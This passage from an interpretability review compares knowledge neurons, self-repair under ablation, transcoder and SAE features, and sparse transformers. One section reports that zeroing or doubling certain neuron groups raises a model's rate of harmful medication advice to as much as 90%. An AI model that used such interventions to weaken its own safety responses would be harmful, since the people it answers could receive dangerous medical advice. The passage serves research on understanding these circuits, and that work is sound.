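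The neurons may also have simpler roles than their names suggest. Balogh classes neuron 2378 among those that suppress wrong candidates, but Stolfo and colleagues had already identified it as an entropy neuron. Neurons that lower the model's confidence would also explain why the block reduces the right token's probability when the context is predictable.

To test knowledge neurons, Balogh applied integrated gradients to this block on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were among the 27 named neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 appeared in the top 20 on at least 16 prompts, regardless of the fact being tested. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability on 17 prompts, and the average change across all 20 prompts was an increase of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons are routing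 infrastructure that strengthens or weakens information attention has already supplied.

The recurrence is good evidence that these eight neurons don't each hold a particular fact. But it doesn't refute Dai and colleagues, who found almost no overlap in BERT between the neurons for facts with different relations. The rise in probability is also odd, because a neuron with a positive integrated-gradients score should be helping the answer. Balogh may have ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, which would include neurons that Dai and colleagues would have excluded. The facts could also be in earlier blocks, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

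### Why removing a used neuron may change nothing

Small ablation effects like those for neuron 2123 may also occur because the model uses the neuron but compensates when it is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the logit of the most likely token.

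In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attribute such self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a sparse set of "anti-erasure" neurons, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026).

Normalisation can repair damage because removing a component often shrinks the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller size enlarges everything that remains. Suppose several neurons add a total of 6 to a logit difference and the stream's size is 2, so the final difference is 6/2 = 3.0. Removing a neuron that supplied 2 of the 6 would lower the difference by 1.0 if the size stayed the same. If the size falls to 1.8, the difference is 4/1.8 = 2.2, a drop of only 0.8.

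Anti-erasure involves neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components wrote. If such a neuron cancels 30% of a contribution of 2.0, removing the contribution's source also removes the cancellation, so the net loss is 1.4 instead of 2.0.

Repair can also be complete. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on "The capital of Ireland is" and raises the logit of "Dublin" by 3 relative to "London". Neuron B, in a later layer, writes the same vector, but A's output keeps B off because $n_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - n_A)$.

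| Neurons set to zero | Activation of A | Activation of B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either neuron alone is enough to produce the logit difference, so removing one at a time makes both look useless. Dai and colleagues' integrated-gradients score gives the same wrong result, because it varies one neuron's activation at a time. As A goes from 0 to 1, B falls from 1 to 0, so the logit difference doesn't change and A scores zero. B also scores zero, because its activation on the prompt is 0.

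### Joint ablation, direct effects and groups

The obvious remedy is to remove neurons together. With $E$ as the fall in the logit difference, the quantity to look for is

$$I = E(A, B) - E(A) - E(B),$$

which is 3 in this example and 0 for two neurons that simply add their effects.

Measuring effects on probabilities can make independent neurons look like backups for each other. Suppose two neurons each contribute 3 to a total logit difference of 6 between the right answer and another token. Removing one neuron lowers the right answer's probability from 0.998 to 0.953, a fall of 0.045, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. Measured on probabilities, $I$ is about 0.41, although neither neuron compensates for the other.

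*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes apparent cases of redundancy, which it calls degenerate knowledge neurons. Two sets of neurons hold the same fact, and the model needs at least one set to be active. The search starts from a list of knowledge neurons and selects those whose removal causes no significant drop in probability. Because the test uses probabilities, some of these neurons could be additive rather than redundant. The search would also miss a pair like A and B, whose scores are zero, because they wouldn't be on the initial list. But testing every pair isn't practical, since even BERT's 36,864 neurons form about 680 million pairs.

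An option that takes less compute is to ablate the important components first and then rank the rest again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on attention heads in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified eight backups for the three name mover heads. Ablating heads one at a time ranked a backup head above another head with probability 0.60, not much better than chance. Removing the name movers first raised this to 0.94. The same approach should work for neurons, and with gradient estimates the second ranking would take no more compute than the first. It still requires a primary set to remove, and single ablations wouldn't reveal A.

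Measuring direct effects can solve that problem. If researchers remove A but hold B at its original activation of 0, the logit difference falls by 3. Doing the same for B has no effect, so researchers can also tell which neuron the model was using. The neuron that Kramár and colleagues found on the Barcelona prompt may be a similar case in a real model, since its direct effect was far larger than its total effect. But direct effects on the logits miss neurons that act through later layers. If A and B both switch on a later neuron that writes "Dublin", neither has any direct effect on the answer.

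When several neurons can do the same job, the role may belong to the group. The claim would be that A and B together supply "Dublin", and removing both would test it. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) takes this approach, extending degenerate knowledge neurons from pairs to larger sets in which several subsets can each express the same fact. The group's role doesn't carry over to its members. In this example, B contributes nothing unless A fails.

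Facts may need group-level descriptions even without any backup. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the right answer. If three mechanisms each add 2 to the right answer's logit and the best wrong answer gets 3, removing any one mechanism leaves the right answer on top. Its logit still falls from 6 to 4, because nothing compensates for the removed mechanism.

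### Tests in newer models

Researchers still use Dai and colleagues' method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find neurons related to social bias. But in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues say it is still unclear how models store facts. They construct MLPs that hold chosen facts instead of searching for facts in trained MLPs.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how many layers a model needs to recall a fact, using 2,000 facts per model and prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They processed the name through a chosen set of layers and, for the layers in between, substituted activations from a prompt about someone else. They looked for sets in which every layer was necessary. These sets averaged 5.9 steps in Llama 3.1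 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a step. If several layers must process a name before the answer is available, no single neuron can do the whole lookup.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, it found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. This could explain why ablating a few knowledge neurons often leaves the answer intact. But the experiment works on whole layers, and they say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper sets in normal operation. These sets may be like neuron B, able to produce the answer but unused while the usual route works.

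In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for single-neuron roles. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or other entity whatever the prompt asks about it. For each of 200 well-known entities, they picked the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5.

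Multiplying the activation of the "Barack Obama" neuron by −3 cut the model's recall score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. However, multiplying by −3 changes the activation four times as much as zeroing it does, and reverses the direction of the vector the neuron writes. The test therefore shows that these neurons can block recall, but it doesn't measure how much recall normally depends on them.

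Yona and colleagues also tried to produce recall by activating a single entity's neuron. They replaced the entity's name in a question with "X" and gave that position an average entity representation. On questions that the model could answer when given the name, a correct answer was among the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The 63.3% is probably too high, because they tried nine activation strengths for each entity and reported the best.

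Some of these neurons may respond to a word rather than an entity. "Troy" shares a neuron with "Helen of Troy", and "Japan" shares one with "Empire of Japan". But the search found the same neuron for Paris in several languages, so a shared spelling can't explain every case.

An entity cell would identify whom the question is about, but other components would still have to supply the spouse or birthplace, so it wouldn't be a knowledge neuron in Dai and colleagues' sense. Even this more limited role conflicts with the results for Michael Jordan in Pythia, where no neuron seemed to matter for all nine facts. The two models may differ, since Yona and colleagues found weaker and less consistent causal effects in the other model families they tested, including Llama and Mistral.

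## Neurons compared with learned features as the unit of a circuit

Because so many neurons are polysemantic, most researchers who trace detailed circuits instead use features learned by a second network. Arora and colleagues questioned this choice by running the same tests on neurons and learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the two directly and found that many of the learned features were near copies of neurons.

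### How learned dictionaries work and what they cost

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector $x$ from inside the model, such as an MLP block's output, and tries to rebuild it from a few features:

$$f_k = g(x \cdot e_k + b_k), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k.$$

Feature $k$ has an encoder vector $e_k$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $d_k$, which it adds to the rebuilt vector $\hat x$. Training pushes $\hat x$ towards $x$ while keeping most activations $f_k$ at zero. The dictionary can have far more features than $x$ has dimensions. In the pentagon example from the first section, two neurons would have to mix five features, but an SAE could give each corner its own decoder vector.

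A transcoder uses the same formula, but $x$ is the MLP block's input and the target is the block's output. For a plain MLP, this formula is the block's own equation with different weights, more units and fewer of them active at once. For example, Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, while one public transcoder for it has about 262,000 features per layer, of which an average of 47 are active on each token.

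Switching from neurons to learned features has several drawbacks. One is reconstruction error, the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. A circuit built from features must either leave this error out, which changes the model's behaviour, or include it as a node that nobody can describe. Researchers also have to train a dictionary for every layer of every model they study.

The features themselves can be misleading. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into narrower ones, such as "US states" into "Texas" and "Ohio". In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some examples it should cover. A "US states" feature might not activate on "Texas" because the Texas feature already contributes what both would have contributed. Researchers were still working on both problems in 2026. *C²R* (2026), for instance, proposes a training penalty to reduce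 them and reports the lowest rates of both among SAEs that reconstruct well.

Dictionaries also depend on their random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different starting weights learned mostly different features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs with some weights frozen at random values. These SAEs did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones at detecting concepts with five features at a time. A version whose decoder vectors could move only slightly preserved the model's predictions about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found features that the model uses.

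### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with learned features on subject-verb agreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the paired prompt has a singular subject. The researchers used four such sentence patterns. They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their means. The learned features came from public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

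Earlier comparisons often treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output as neurons. Circuits made of actual neurons, which are in the hidden layer, were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity, which makes the hidden layer's axes special but not the output's. A single neuron's output vector usually has nonzero entries in nearly all of the 4,096 output coordinates, so a task that depended on one neuron would seem to depend on thousands of coordinates.

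Ranking units with integrated gradients still produced neuron circuits somewhat larger than SAE circuits of the same quality. Ranking them with RelP eliminated this size difference. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

This benchmark probably suits neurons, because the model only has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and Niu and colleagues had already found a single plural neuron in BERT. But the comparison also favours the SAEs in one way, because Arora and colleagues include the reconstruction error as a node in SAE circuits, and one such node can carry a lot of information. Arora and colleagues report that further results for two Gemma 2 models support the same conclusion.

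A circuit with few neurons can still have too many connections to read. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### The Dallas circuit, neuron by neuron

Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first derives Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues later traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept the 257 neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total.

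From these they picked 23 by hand because their automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that match the ones in Claude: "capital" and "state" with six neurons each, "say a capital" with four, "say Austin" with three, and "Dallas" and "Texas" with two each. Arora and colleagues find this match striking, but anyone who searches 257 descriptions for the steps of a known answer is likely to find some that fit, since the prompt mentions Dallas, states and capitals. Some fits are also loose. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

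Steering is better evidence. The researchers chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group of neurons, and steering five of the groups changed the model's top prediction in the way their labels suggest. Steering the six neurons in the "state" group didn't change it. This failure is informative because the free choice of multiplier makes success easier. The model may not need these six neurons, or some of the 234 neurons the researchers set aside may do the same job.

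Neuron 8079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, has the clearest single-neuron role. It is described as responding to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals, and it acts through negative activations. The researchers scaled its activation from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". If the model needed the neuron for the task in general, changing its activation would have produced random errors instead. The experiment doesn't show whether the neuron also matters for text unrelated to capitals.

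Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need a principled way to group and describe them. Circuits made of learned features have the same problem. Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that circuits from cross-layer transcoders contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts.

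### Grouping neurons automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping. They argue that top-activating texts and the logit lens say too little about a neuron's place in a circuit, because both look only at the token where the neuron activates. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. *ADAG* therefore gives each neuron a profile with two lists:

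$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial n}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = n\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial n},$$

where $n$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the embedding of prompt token $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the logit of candidate answer $j$. The first list estimates how much each token contributes to the activation, and the second how much the neuron contributes to each logit.

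Two neurons belong together if their input lists are similar and their output lists are similar. If $s$ and $t$ are the cosine similarities of the input and output lists, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is the harmonic mean $2st/(s+t)$. If two neurons respond to the same tokens, with $s = 0.9$, but have nearly unrelated effects, with $t = 0.1$, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If they have opposite effects, the combined similarity is zero, which keeps neurons that promote "Austin" apart from neurons that suppress it.

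With 64 groups, this rule put almost no neurons with opposite effects in the same group. When the researchers clustered the joined lists with k-means, a standard algorithm, 10% of the pairs within groups had opposite effects. But the groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score is 0.19, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and around 0 means overlapping ones. The researchers also set the number of groups by hand.

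On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group the system labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when zeroed alone. The automatic groups thus recover the two steps that people had found by hand.

The researchers also used a simulator to score human and automatic descriptions of eight hand-made groups, much as Choi and colleagues did for single neurons. The two kinds of description scored about the same for inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the automatic ones scored higher for outputs (0.81 compared with 0.65). As in that earlier comparison, the automatic descriptions had an advantage, here because each was chosen as the best of 20 attempts using the same score.

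*ADAG*'s most practical test uses a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give harmful advice about medication, which it did in 28% of 50 responses. The table shows the rate after the researchers zeroed or doubled all the neurons in a group.

| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
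| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first row fits its label, since removing a safety response should make harmful advice more common. But two other labels suggest the opposite of what happened. Zeroing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, and zeroing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The method can find small groups of neurons that strongly affect a behaviour, but its labels don't reliably predict the direction of the effect.

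*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simpler approach, in which a language model groups neurons or features based on their descriptions. On similar questions about capitals, this approach found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Grouping by description alone would also have produced the "state" group, so such groups need causal tests too.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

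If a transcoder and an MLP block do the same job with the same kind of equation, the transcoder might learn some of the block's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They treated each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron.

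Most dictionaries contain a small, distinct cluster of such features, which are active on average more than ten times as often as other features. The table gives their share in Gemma 3 models at a layer two-thirds of the way through, using the threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
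| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features' share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary, that they account for over half of all activations in late layers, therefore slightly overstates the result. Neuron features are much rarer in the early layers of circuits, where they make up at most a third of the nodes.

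For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both members of a pair.

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

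Over 85% of neuron features recur in the other run. In the smallest transcoder, these features account for 78% of all the features that recur. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubles the number of recurring features. The total of 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately.

These transcoders use a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The result is quite different for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. At a similar width, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features aren't copies of neurons. They say they can't explain these features. Most of the public transcoders they studied use JumpReLU, so we can't conclude that only neuron features are stable.

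Another test compares the slopes of the MLP block and the transcoder, meaning how each one's output changes when the input changes slightly. If the slopes differ, a circuit traced through the transcoder will have the wrong connections. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of slopes. It was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for its neuron features alone, and 0.05 for the remaining features. Neurons have an advantage on this measure because the block's slopes are a sum of contributions from its neurons. Even so, 0.3 is low for a network that is supposed to imitate the block.

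Three public transcoders contain features that match the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, and these copies also have a causal effect. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the drop that Feucht and colleagues saw when they zeroed the neurons. Some weaker features write to the same directions, but only the features that match the neurons had strong effects.

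### What transcoders capture that neurons miss

Transcoders reproduce a block's output much better than a few neurons do. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance left unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, the sparse neurons preserved the model's final predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the block's output less accurately.

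Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But they trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, while using the public transcoders as released. The comparison would be fairer if the transcoders received the same extra training. In circuits with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders explained more of the computation than neurons did, while the TopK transcoders explained less.

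Transcoders most clearly outperform neurons at detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 such pairs, the researchers looked for units that distinguish texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of the two words. They scored each unit by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best transcoder feature between 0.96 and 0.99.

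The text that most activated the chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. A neuron can score well on the first measure without being a detector for the pair. Suppose its activation is 3 on "security" after "social", 1 on "security" elsewhere, and 10 on some unrelated word. It separates the test examples perfectly, even though it responds most strongly to the unrelated word.

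This advantage depends on how researchers train the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, the best transcoder feature's top text contained the pair in 21.7% of cases with one training method and 2.6% with another. Neurons also did slightly better than transcoders on 113 broader classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment, code and toxicity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean AUC with one unit was 0.856 for neurons and 0.845 for transcoder features. But the word-pair results show that a neuron can have a high AUC without representing the concept.

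Transcoder features are also easier to interpret at lower activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the units' highest activations. When they came from the whole range of activations, its score fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features. This is a disadvantage of using neurons in circuits, because Choi and colleagues found that a neuron can matter at activations far below its maximum.

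Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by ignoring weak activations and treating neurons with activations above a threshold as if they were SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neurons treated this way can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. This result supports using neurons where they are strongly active, but it is not evidence about activations below the threshold.

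Gemma 3 4B's translation of the Russian word for "red" shows how a transcoder can separate a neuron's meanings. The model uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 for this translation and has no dedicated "red" neuron there. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into each of its features here, and some of these features respond only to "red". When such a feature is active, the neuron's activations form a separate cluster, so the feature seems to pick out a real part of what the neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary and are unsure how far the model itself represents the concepts that only transcoders capture.

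### Models trained to have sparse neurons

Researchers can train a model whose neurons have to specialise, instead of interpreting polysemantic neurons after training. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer contribute at each token.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 random neurons in the sparse model, then used it to decide whether the neuron was active on new texts. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 60.5% of the time for an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% of the time for an ordinary model of the same width, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity.

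The circuits are also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98, and keeping only 11 neurons preserves 95% of that probability. Some respond to words such as "something", others to hunger or a named character, and the last ones promote "eat". Korznikov and colleagues searched for circuits on 15 more prompts, and 14 needed fewer than about 50 neurons, with a median of 12. They set all other neurons to zero, a natural replacement value because nearly all of them are already at zero.

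The cost is a wider model. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted their loss with

$$\text{loss} = 1.696\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream and $K$ is the number of active neurons. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and it takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to make up for that. Compared with an ordinary model the price is higher. The sparse model has 32 neurons per dimension, while the ordinary model with the same loss has only 4, so it needs eight times as many neurons.

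Because the model's true units are known, it can also be used to test dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest learned feature was 0.709 for the transcoder but only 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE reconstructed the output with only 3.8% error, even though its features mostly did not match the neurons' output vectors.

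The researchers then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each new neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One new neuron combined words for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts when a model has to fit many features into few neurons. The experiment doesn't show that large language models have such sparse features, because the researchers supplied them.

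Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse rather than the activations in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Korznikov and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as compact and open to inspection. This approach should reduce capability, because a model with most of its weights at zero has fewer left to fit its training data.

The sparse models' small vocabulary of concepts limits what they can show. Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond models of this size. Mixture-of-experts models are the closest large-scale equivalent, because they have many neurons per layer but use only a few groups of them on each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the top text of the best neuron contained the right word pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with none in Gemma 3 4B. Korznikov and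 colleagues cite evidence that the units in mixture-of-experts models are still polysemantic, which is more consistent with a rate of 20% than with one near 100%.
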